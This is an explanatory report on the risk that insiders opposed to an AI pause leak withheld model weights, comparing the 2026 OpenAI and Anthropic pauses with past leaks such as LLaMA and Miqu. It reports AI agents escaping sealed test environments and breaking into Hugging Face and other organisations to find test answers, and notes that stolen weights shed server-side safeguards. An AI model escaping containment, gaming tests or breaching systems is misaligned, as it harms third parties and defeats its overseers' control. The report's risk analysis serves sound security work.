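# Insiders who oppose an AI pause and the risk that they leak withheld model weights

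## What a withheld model is, and what happened in the pauses of 2026

An AI pause is a deliberate halt, by one or more developers, to training, using or releasing models above some level of capability. The models usually remain as files on the developer's machines, where some employees, contractors and staff of partner firms can still reach them. People with this authorised access are insiders, and some of them may disagree with the decision to hold a model back. An insider leak occurs when one of them transfers the model without authorisation to the public, a rival company or a government. In 2026 two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each held back a model because of what it could do to other people's computer systems.

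### Weights, and why one copy is enough

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a string of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The constants in that calculation are the model weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are good, and the trained weights are then stored as numbers in a set of files.

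Anyone who has the weights, enough suitable chips and software that puts the numbers in the right layers can run the model anywhere without the developer's help, and can train it further for other purposes. The developer bears nearly all the expense. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the model at the centre of its pause, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Running a copy takes a small fraction of that number.

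A copy also lacks many of the original's safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but they also run filters, monitors and account checks on their own servers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards on the servers have to catch the rest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in one test of whether a model would attack the systems around it, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. Whoever runs a stolen copy chooses which software and instructions to use.

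A copy of the weights keeps the refusals the model learned in training, but whoever holds the copy can train them away. The evidence comes from open weights, which developers publish for anyone to download. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that malicious users can alter such models to get past their safeguards, and that the developer has very little control over what anyone does with them.

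Publication is irreversible for the same reason. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can fix a weakness, close an account or withdraw the model. Published weights are on the machines of everyone who downloaded them. A website can remove the link, but nobody can find and delete the private copies, and anyone who has one can share it again. A developer who has withheld a model too cautiously can still release it later, but cannot undo a leak.

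### Three decisions called a pause

A developer that announces a pause may have stopped training, restricted internal use or delayed a release. These leave different things on the disks.

Stopping training leaves the weights in their last saved state, which may already be a working model because developers save versions as they go. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mentions "snapshots" from various points in training, as well as a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. A list of what a pause has to protect should include these too. If the halted run was meant to produce a successor, the current model is unaffected.

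Restricting internal use means letting fewer people or projects run a model that already works. Anthropic did this on a very small scale in February 2026, when it delayed widespread use of an early version of Mythos Preview by its own staff for a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. Permission to run a model is separate from permission to access its weight files, so a developer can stop staff from running a model without removing their access to its weights.

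A withheld model is a trained model whose developer has decided not to release it, or not to release it yet, because of its risks. The developer usually keeps the finished model, and staff often use it every day because it may be the best tool they have.

### OpenAI, July to September 2026

OpenAI made all three decisions within about two months. In July it was testing the hacking ability of several models with deliberately reduced safeguards. AI agents (instances of a model that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. No human had told them to do this. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its investigators linked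 the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It quarantined the research model's weights and suspended work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with a path to the internet.

OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt on the latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training. The company published that account on 18 August, when the halt was already over, so it must have begun by 4 August. The halt therefore came before the finding about Astra for which the pause is better known.

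That finding came on 7 August. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. After several days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, including stronger protection for the weights. It also told the White House that it would delay the release, an official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

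When OpenAI announced the two-week halt on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other projects that had not yet moved to the more secure systems. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The article also reports that OpenAI had already classed Astra as "Critical", but in its own post that day OpenAI said only that the model "may meet" the threshold.

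The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the "Critical" threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that it judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. On 3 September it released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow within days, and kept the most advanced hacking capabilities for a small group of testers.

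The difference between "may meet" and "meets" matters for dissent because OpenAI held Astra back for 25 days on a finding that it openly called preliminary. An employee who thought the company was overreacting was disputing something the company had not yet settled either. Such an employee could also point to a competitor, Anthropic, which had said on 14 August that its own most capable models would need no pause provided that it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

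OpenAI had a working version of Astra throughout. The large run that it held until 28 August was for future versions. The existing model was complete enough to test against hardened browsers and operating systems, and before its release OpenAI had already published ten mathematical results that it credited to Astra. The period that matters for the risk of a leak is the 27 days between the finding and the release, when only OpenAI had this capable and sought-after model.

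### Claude Mythos Preview, withheld without a training pause

Anthropic's case is simpler and probably closer to what most withheld models will look like. The company began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. On 7 April, after staff had been working with it for six weeks, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave more than 40 technology firms and other institutions access for defensive security work only, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

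Anthropic continued training and kept using the model. A company risk report describes Mythos Preview as "used heavily within Anthropic" for coding, data generation and other work. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision to withhold the model does not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's staff therefore had the company's judgement of the risk, which is easier to disagree with than a published threshold requiring stronger safeguards, which OpenAI could cite to its staff.

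In *Claude Mythos*, the newsletter writer thezvi called Mythos the first model since GPT-2, an OpenAI text generator from 2019, that its developer at first kept from the public entirely. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. He thinks the caution about it was still reasonable and that the danger from Mythos is far more concrete, but someone inclined to doubt developers' warnings could see GPT-2 as a reason to doubt the warnings about Mythos too.

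On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a new model of the same class in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners received Claude Mythos 5, which has those safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) presents the release as a public version of the withheld model. Because it was a different model, Mythos Preview was still withheld and its weights still needed protecting.

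Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that by late November both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. People inside the companies were debating whether to keep future models internal for good or stop training new ones. One of the unreleased models, a research version of Claude, had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for over 150 years. Staff can see what is lost when such a model is held back, and they will weigh it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson was talking about how the company trains and uses its models, but the point also applies to theft.

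### Leak, hack and escape

Weights can get out in several ways, and news reports tend to call all of them leaks. In an insider leak, a person with authorised access decides to move the weights. In an outside hack, the intruder first has to obtain access. In a model escape, the model itself gets past the controls around it without any human decision, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic reviewed its records after that incident and found that several Claude models had also got out of supposedly sealed test environments and broken into three organisations.

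Limiting who and what can reach the weights helps against insiders, foreign intelligence services and misbehaving agents. Fair decisions, good morale and lawful ways to object work only on people who already have access. A developer that tightened its security after a model escape, as OpenAI did, may also have made an insider leak more difficult, but it has not addressed the reasons someone might attempt one.

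A real incident can fit more than one of these categories. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private chat group began using it without permission. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with information from an earlier breach at another company, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. A contractor counts as an insider, and the headline uses the word "leaked". But the group was using a model that still ran on systems it did not control, and a developer can shut off that kind of access. Anthropic said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems (Tech Brew, 2026). Neither account suggests that the group was protesting against the restriction.

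Other incidents did not involve weights. Fortune (2026) reported that in March Anthropic accidentally published around 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, which the company attributed to human error in packaging a release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, reported that in the autumn OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers and a programme manager who had allegedly shared sensitive details with an outside group that tests AI models. That case concerns information about models, which outsiders cannot run as they could run weights.

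No insider is publicly known to have leaked a model out of opposition to a pause. This is limited reassurance, because the pauses so far have been few and short, and the staff who disagreed at both companies could expect a release before long. A model that its developer never intends to release would put more strain on such staff. A leak to a rival or a government might also stay secret for years. Estimates of the risk have to rely on related cases, mainly restricted weights that leaked for other reasons and people in other fields who gave away secrets because they believed it was right.

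## Learning from restricted weights that have leaked: LLaMA, Miqu and others

The best documented of these related cases is LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, but about a week after the announcement they had leaked and anyone could download them.

### LLaMA: a week from application form to torrent

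The LLaMA models had between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Meta wrote in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it wanted researchers without large computing budgets to be able to study such models. It offered the models under a non-commercial research licence, partly to "prevent misuse", and decided on access case by case. Academics could apply, as could people in government, civil society and industrial laboratories anywhere in the world.

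The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that Meta's LLaMA models appeared as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March. Torrent downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central copy to remove. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to 2 March and attributes it to a user called "llamanon", who uploaded the smallest and largest models.

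Much of the public evidence about the source of the leak comes from Shawn Presser (username shawwn), an independent researcher who was one of the early downloaders. He published the transcript of an interview he gave three days after the leak. The torrent was going to take him more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link to Meta's servers in one of them. Whoever made the torrent had apparently left in the link Meta had supplied for fetching the weights.

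Presser told his followers about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. This made little difference. He then spent 90 minutes uploading a full copy to a commercial storage service, and he assumed that thousands of people downloaded the models from there.

For the first few days, many users thought the leaked models were poor. Presser traced the problem to the default settings in Meta's text-generation software. After changing them, he judged the largest model to be close to OpenAI's GPT-3. Disappointing early reviews should therefore give little reassurance to a developer whose weights have just leaked.

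### Who leaked LLaMA, and why

The link left in the torrent by mistake is the best clue to the leaker's identity. If Meta generated a separate link for each approved applicant, as Presser supposed, it could check this one against its own list. He also thought the leaker was an approved outsider, not a Meta employee. Both are reasonable guesses by someone outside Meta, which has not publicly named anyone.

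Even a match would identify only the person Meta had sent the link to. That person might have posted the torrent, passed the link to a colleague who did, or lost control of their email account. An applicant could also have given false details. A developer would need better vetting to stop dishonest applicants, though vetting does little to prevent carelessness.

Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* noted that Meta did not deny the leak and carried the company's statement in full. In it, a spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. According to Vice, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

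The leaker's motive is undocumented. Presser explained that he spread the weights because he thought language models were hard to use for harm and that the benefits would outweigh the damage by at least ten to one. He evidently disagreed with the restriction and acted on that view, but spreading weights that have already leaked is a much smaller step than leaking them. A leaker can count on people like him to distribute the weights further.

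### Meta's response

Meta asked websites to remove the copies. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced one such request on a page that hosted LLaMA. In *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta's agents complained to GitHub, a code-sharing site, about Presser's download script. They alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the script also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 projects. By then the torrent had been circulating for 17 days, and it did not depend on GitHub.

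In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, said Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. After a leak, only people who respect the licence still follow it.

In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). They called the spread of the weights regrettable but predictable, and wrote that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to stop them passing the weights on. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own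 systems instead. Meta's decision to give researchers the weights mattered most, because they would have had no files to post if they had only used the model on Meta's systems.

The leak did not persuade Meta to guard its weights more closely. In March, the company said that it would not give up its open research practices, according to *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023). Zuckerberg later declined to comment on the letter, but the company reaffirmed its commitment to open science, VentureBeat reported. VentureBeat also reported that by the summer Meta was moving towards a commercial release of its next model. Meta later launched Llama 2.

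### Miqu: a customer's copy of an old model

Mistral, a French AI company, lost control of a model in a similar way in January 2024, but its chief executive soon explained where the copy had come from. On or about 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, linked to it on 4chan that day. On one benchmark it came close to GPT-4, then the strongest language model available. Some users took the name to mean "Mistral quantized". According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, others suspected a publicity stunt because Mistral had recently released another model by torrent.

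Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that the model was the company's. He blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and had since moved on to better models. The leaked copy was quantised and watermarked.

A quantised model stores its weights with fewer digits than the original. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and a model with N weights of b bits each takes up N × b ÷ 8 bytes. A model with 70 billion weights therefore takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides a group of weights by a shared scale, rounds each result to one of 16 whole numbers, and stores those numbers along with the scale. If the scale is 0.1, a weight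 of 0.337 is stored as 3, which the software later converts back to 0.3.

The rounding loses some accuracy but lets the model run on cheaper machines, which is why developers and their customers make quantised copies. The loss may be small, since the copy of Miqu that testers compared with GPT-4 was quantised. A list of what a pause has to protect should therefore include the quantised copies as well as the originals. The copies are easy to overlook because the staff who made them may think of them as conveniences for testing or for serving customers.

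A watermark is a hidden mark that can show which copy a leaked file came from. Mensch did not name the employee or say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. "Over-enthusiastic" is his description of the employee's motive, not the employee's own. He also had reason to play down the leak, since he used the same statement to promise better models soon.

Mistral left the files up. Mensch's only public comment on the Hugging Face page was a joke that the poster "might consider attribution". The model was old, and by his account Mistral had already distributed it "quite openly", so the company had little to gain from a takedown.

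### Stable Diffusion 1.5: a co-developer ends a delay

There is no sign in either of those cases that the leaker was protesting a decision to withhold a model. The closest case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version of a popular image generator, which one of its developers published in October 2022 while another was still withholding it.

Runway and Stability AI both had a claim to the model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Patrick Esser of Runway, a creative software company, and Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich with leading the original project. Stability AI contributed computing power and its own team's work. Runway could publish the new version because it had helped make it and had a copy.

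When Runway put the weights on Hugging Face, Stability AI asked the site to take them down. In the discussion *Legal issue(s)*, the Hugging Face staff member julien-c told users that Stability AI had called the upload "a leak of their IP [intellectual property]". Runway's chief executive replied there that no breach had occurred, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the case. According to Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, Stability AI released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion the next month.

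Users in the Hugging Face discussion attributed the delay to worries about explicit images and to pressure from a member of Congress, but neither company confirmed this there. Many users thanked Runway for keeping a promise to release the model and for refusing to censor it. One critic feared that the release had destroyed any future for open-source AI by provoking lawmakers. Another complained that Runway had traded on a name that Stability AI had made famous.

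Unlike an employee who leaks weights because they disagree with a pause, Runway acted under its own name and could argue that it had the right to publish. One user pointed out that the licence on earlier versions allowed anyone to redistribute models built from them. The agreement between the two companies was never made public, so an outsider cannot tell whether this was a leak.

The case still matters to anyone who runs a pause jointly with other organisations. Any organisation that holds the weights can end the pause alone, and may sincerely believe it has the right to. Before any dispute about release arises, the partners need to settle in writing who may release the model.

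### Early uploads, and an unproved leak in 2026

Weights can also leak shortly before launch because someone prepares the release carelessly. In July 2024 Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, appeared online just before its official release. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* describes an accidental exposure of almost 820 gigabytes on Hugging Face, while NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, gives 763.84. The two figures agree if the second is in gibibytes, which are slightly larger than gigabytes. Apparently the page's owner had not made it private in time, but the cause is uncertain because both sources are newsletters and neither names the owner.

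The early upload did little damage because Meta was about to publish the model anyway. The same mistake with a withheld model would be as bad as a deliberate leak. The danger is greatest when a developer decides on a pause late, after staff have begun preparing the release and put files on outside platforms. Anthropic made a comparable mistake with documents in March 2026. Its content management system made uploaded files public by default, which exposed nearly 3,000 of them, including some that described an unreleased model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*.

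Nobody has publicly confirmed a leak of a leading developer's withheld weights in 2025 or 2026, but there has been at least one claim. In November 2026 an anonymous user, burner22, offered in *numbat* what purported to be a snapshot of an unreleased Anthropic model with about 14 trillion weights. The file list included only the first of 772 pieces, and burner22 promised that the rest were on their way. The page recorded 5,846 downloads in a month.

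The uploader's evidence is weak. "Numbat" is supposed to be a codename from the Claude Code source that Anthropic accidentally published in March, but anyone who had read that code could have copied the name. The files are said to be consistent with one another, which a careful forger could also arrange. The claimed total of 7.72 terabytes is roughly right for 14 trillion weights at four bits each, but anyone could have calculated a plausible size.

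On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. He added that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*). He was explaining the delay rather than answering the uploader, so his statement does not settle whether the uploader's claim is true. That claim should count as unproved, and it adds nothing to an estimate of how often weights leak.

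### The established cases compared

In three of the four established cases the copy probably came from outside the company that was restricting the model.

| Case | Who held the copy | How many had access | Known motive | Source identified? | What the developer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022 | Runway, a co-developer | Unknown; at least two organisations | Runway said it wanted to continue its mission of empowering creators | Yes; it published under its own name | Stability AI requested a takedown, withdrew it, and released version 2.0 the next month |
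| LLaMA, March 2023 | Someone with a Meta download link, probably an approved researcher | Not public when the senators asked in June 2023 | None documented | Not publicly | Meta disabled the link, requested takedowns and continued its open releases |
| Miqu, January 2024 | An employee of an early-access customer | Unknown; "a few" customers | "Over-enthusiastic", according to Mistral's chief executive | Mistral traced it to a customer's employee but published no name | Mistral left the files up and joked about attribution |
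| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | The unnamed owner of a Hugging Face page | Unknown | Apparently none; an accident | Not publicly | Meta published the model as planned |

The access column is the biggest obstacle to estimating risk because it doesn't give the number of people who had received LLaMA's weights. One leak in a week among 50 recipients would suggest a much higher risk per person than one among 5,000. The LLaMA case shows that widely distributed weights can leak quickly, but we can't calculate a rate without the number of recipients.

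These leaks came from outsiders, which is a good reason to begin with partners when checking who holds a withheld model. It is weaker evidence that employees are unlikely to leak. Meta and Mistral gave weights to outsiders, who usually have less to lose than staff with a salary and a career at the company. Employees who wanted these models to be public also had little reason to leak them, because both companies regularly published weights.

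The form of access matters as much as the number of people who have it. Anthropic could shut out the group that got into Claude Mythos Preview, but Meta could not take back files it had already sent to researchers.

### How far the cases apply to a dangerous model

None of these developers had said that releasing the model could be catastrophic. Meta was concerned about misuse in general. The senators' examples of what LLaMA would produce included a message for tricking someone's parents out of money, which is harmful but far less serious than breaking into well-defended computer systems. Mistral seems to have restricted its model for commercial reasons.

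Higher stakes could make an insider either less or more likely to leak. Someone who would casually post an old chatbot may refuse to post a model that can attack hospitals or banks. But a more capable model could also bring larger benefits, and an insider who thinks the developer has exaggerated the danger will see more good being withheld. Past leaks cannot show which effect is stronger, because none of the leakers had to weigh a serious official warning.

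These cases may also mislead staff about the consequences of leaking. Mistral responded with a joke, Stability AI backed down, and no penalty for the LLaMA leaker became public. A developer that withholds a model as dangerous would have good reason to react more severely, but its staff may not expect that unless it tells them before a leak.

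## Recognising the convictions that could lead someone to leak

Past leakers left little record of their reasons, but people who work in AI often voice two beliefs that could lead an insider to leak. One is that powerful models should be open to everyone. The other is that rivals will soon build whatever a developer holds back, so a pause only gives them the lead. Neither belief is enough by itself, because an insider who thinks a pause is a mistake still has to conclude that releasing the weights would do more good than harm, that nobody will correct the mistake in time by other means, and that the decision is theirs to make.

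### The case for open weights

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported 25 signers at launch, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the number at 235 by 2 August.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues largely from access and competition. With open weights, a university or small firm can build on an advanced model without paying to train one. Customers can run the model on their own machines, and no supplier can take it away. The signers also argue from safety. Closed models, they write, "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas many independent researchers can look for faults in an open one. They add that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need equally capable models.

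Hugging Face had to defend itself with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, makes a related complaint that volunteers who maintain open-source software cannot find as many security bugs if they are outside the programmes that offer the strongest models.

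Fear of monopoly may make someone angrier about a pause than any of this does. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, compares people who own their AI to "free yeomen" and people who only rent it on a company's terms to "corporate serfs". Sanfilippo objects that a few chief executives nobody selected for the task are making hard choices for humanity. He adds that slowing AI down does hidden harm, because people will die of illnesses that faster progress might have cured.

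Some critics go further and doubt that the safety concerns are sincere. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies with closed models stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones. After Anthropic declined to sign the letter, one critic wrote that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy", as The Next Web reported. An employee who shares this suspicion may see an announced pause as a business decision. The suspicion is harder to dismiss when the developer keeps using the model it withholds, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

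### Anthropic's reply, and a harder calculation

Anthropic published a response by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He denied ever having sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signers about access, competition and customers' control, but disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects wide access to help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years at best. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

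The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who gains more from a given capability, and the answer may differ between fields. For example, a software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it (although users may wait longer for the update), but no one can immunise a population that quickly.

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the expected deaths from openly releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He took COVID-19's death toll as about 30 million and guessed that open release would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. His overall estimate, which he calls very uncertain, was about 100,000 a year.

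He still thought the benefits of releasing such models probably outweighed the harms. He put the chance that AI eventually takes control from humans at about 30%, and expected open weights to reduce that chance a little by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of AI. A small reduction in a risk that large can outweigh 100,000 deaths a year.

A thoughtful insider could use the same reasoning to justify a leak, and their confidence would rest on guesses about the largest and least certain quantities. Greenblatt was more cautious. He declined to campaign for such releases, and said that a company making one without the approval of an impartial and legitimate third party would be taking "a unilateral and aggressive action". He also expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or copy themselves and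 survive without human help. The models developers withheld in 2026 are closer to those limits than the ones he was writing about.

### Why supporting open weights is different from supporting leaks

A company can favour open models in general and still think a particular model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI, for example, had signed the open-weights letter by 2 August and began withholding GPT-6 Astra on 7 August.

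The letter's signers accept that nobody can recall published weights. They do not discuss insiders, but they want the law to address "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they distinguish from legitimate ways of learning from another company's model. Sanfilippo, who thinks open models are the mildest of AI's risks, says more bluntly that "the real risk is leaks, not releases". He reasons that developers test open models before publishing them, and usually publish them after similar models have been available for some time as paid services. A leaked model may have had neither the tests nor the period of supervised use.

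A developer who plans an open release can also prepare the model for it. Greenblatt recommends removing virology data before training, which he guesses might cut the risk from bioterrorism by a factor of two or three. An insider who copies a model built for use behind a company's filters gets one without this preparation.

The scrutiny argument is a serious one during a pause, because outsiders cannot check the developer's claim that the model is dangerous. But the developer can let independent researchers test the model on its own systems without making the weights public. Greenblatt thinks that better access for safety researchers would make open weights much less valuable. Researchers who depend on the developer for access are less independent than those with their own copy, so the terms of access matter. Even so, such testing would address much of the complaint without giving the model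 to everyone.

The monopoly argument is harder to answer, particularly if a developer means to keep a model internal for good, because a leak would break the monopoly. But the employee who leaked it would be deciding for everyone else without having been chosen to, which is the main complaint against the chief executives. Sanfilippo himself proposes a joint safety organisation with experts from around the world and the recognition of governments.

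Managers should not treat support for open weights as a warning sign. Hundreds of companies publicly hold that view, and a list of employees who share it would be long and include almost no leakers. Remarks that would justify an employee releasing the weights on their own deserve more attention, such as that a leak would do no real harm, or that someone has a duty to act because the company will never listen. Even these are usually just talk, but they are a good reason for a manager to ask what the person thinks is wrong with the pause.

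### The argument that rivals will get there anyway

The second belief is about competition, and someone can hold it without caring about openness at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. Several other developers are working towards the same capabilities, and some are close behind.
2. One developer's pause does not slow the others down.
3. The dangerous capability will therefore arrive at about the same time whether or not this developer pauses.
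4. The pause changes only who has it first, and the new leader may be less careful or less friendly.
5. Ending the pause, by a leak if necessary, therefore costs little and may help.

The first two steps have respectable support. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Sanfilippo expects Chinese progress to continue regardless of US policy on chip exports. Even signers of the Pacing the Frontier statement, who work for the leading developers and want a slowdown, said that one company cannot achieve it alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

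The third step depends on how far behind the rivals are, and headlines are a poor guide to that. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July, beat the leading American models in one set of tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But British and American government testers found it significantly worse than the latest frontier models at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). An employee who had read only the Axios report would have thought a pause over hacking ability more futile than it was.

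### How far behind open and Chinese models are

Evaluators usually express the gap as a length of time, by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) did this with an index of general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured hacking ability, as did Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese model with its own combined measure, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

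| Source and date | Model | Ability | Time behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American) | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, tests in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese) | General | About 8 months |

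The estimates differ partly because the evaluators used different tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single figure hides large differences between abilities. AISI found differences even within hacking. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short, separate tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack across a company network. Someone running a pause should use the gap for the ability that prompted the pause. For OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, that ability was hacking, and the most recent estimate of the hacking gap is about twice Raschka's figure for general ability.

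The gap has also changed over time. AISI had found that open models were six to ten months behind on hacking through most of 2025. It cautioned that its newer result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

These figures all count from a closed model's public release. Developers have their models before that, as Raschka notes, so open models are further behind the best private ones. If a developer would have released a model after a pause of p months, and open models match released ones g months later, a leak t months into the pause makes the capability public about p + g − t months early. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its finding, so with Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months, a leak on the first day would have given everyone Astra's hacking ability about seven to eight months early.

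Contrary to the second step of the argument, open models may take somewhat longer to match the model if its developer never releases it. Rivals catch up partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and they cannot distil a model they cannot use. Amodei argues that large-scale distillation brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, and that their limited supply of chips would otherwise keep them further back.

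Rivals may also have private models. Amodei worries most about a model that an authoritarian government trains in secret, and no test of public models would reveal it. The gap to a secret rival could therefore be smaller than any figure in the table. But a rival that close would gain little from a leak, which would mainly help everyone else.

### What a leak would add

Even if the first four steps are right and a careful developer is giving up its lead, a leak to the public would not restore that lead. Every competitor could download the model on the same day, including those half a year behind. They could study its design as well as run it, and those with enough chips could train it further. An employee who fears that China will overtake the United States would be giving Chinese developers the best American model. A leak to a single American competitor would avoid this at first, but the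 employee would have to trust that competitor's judgement and security, and the weights could then escape from a second place.

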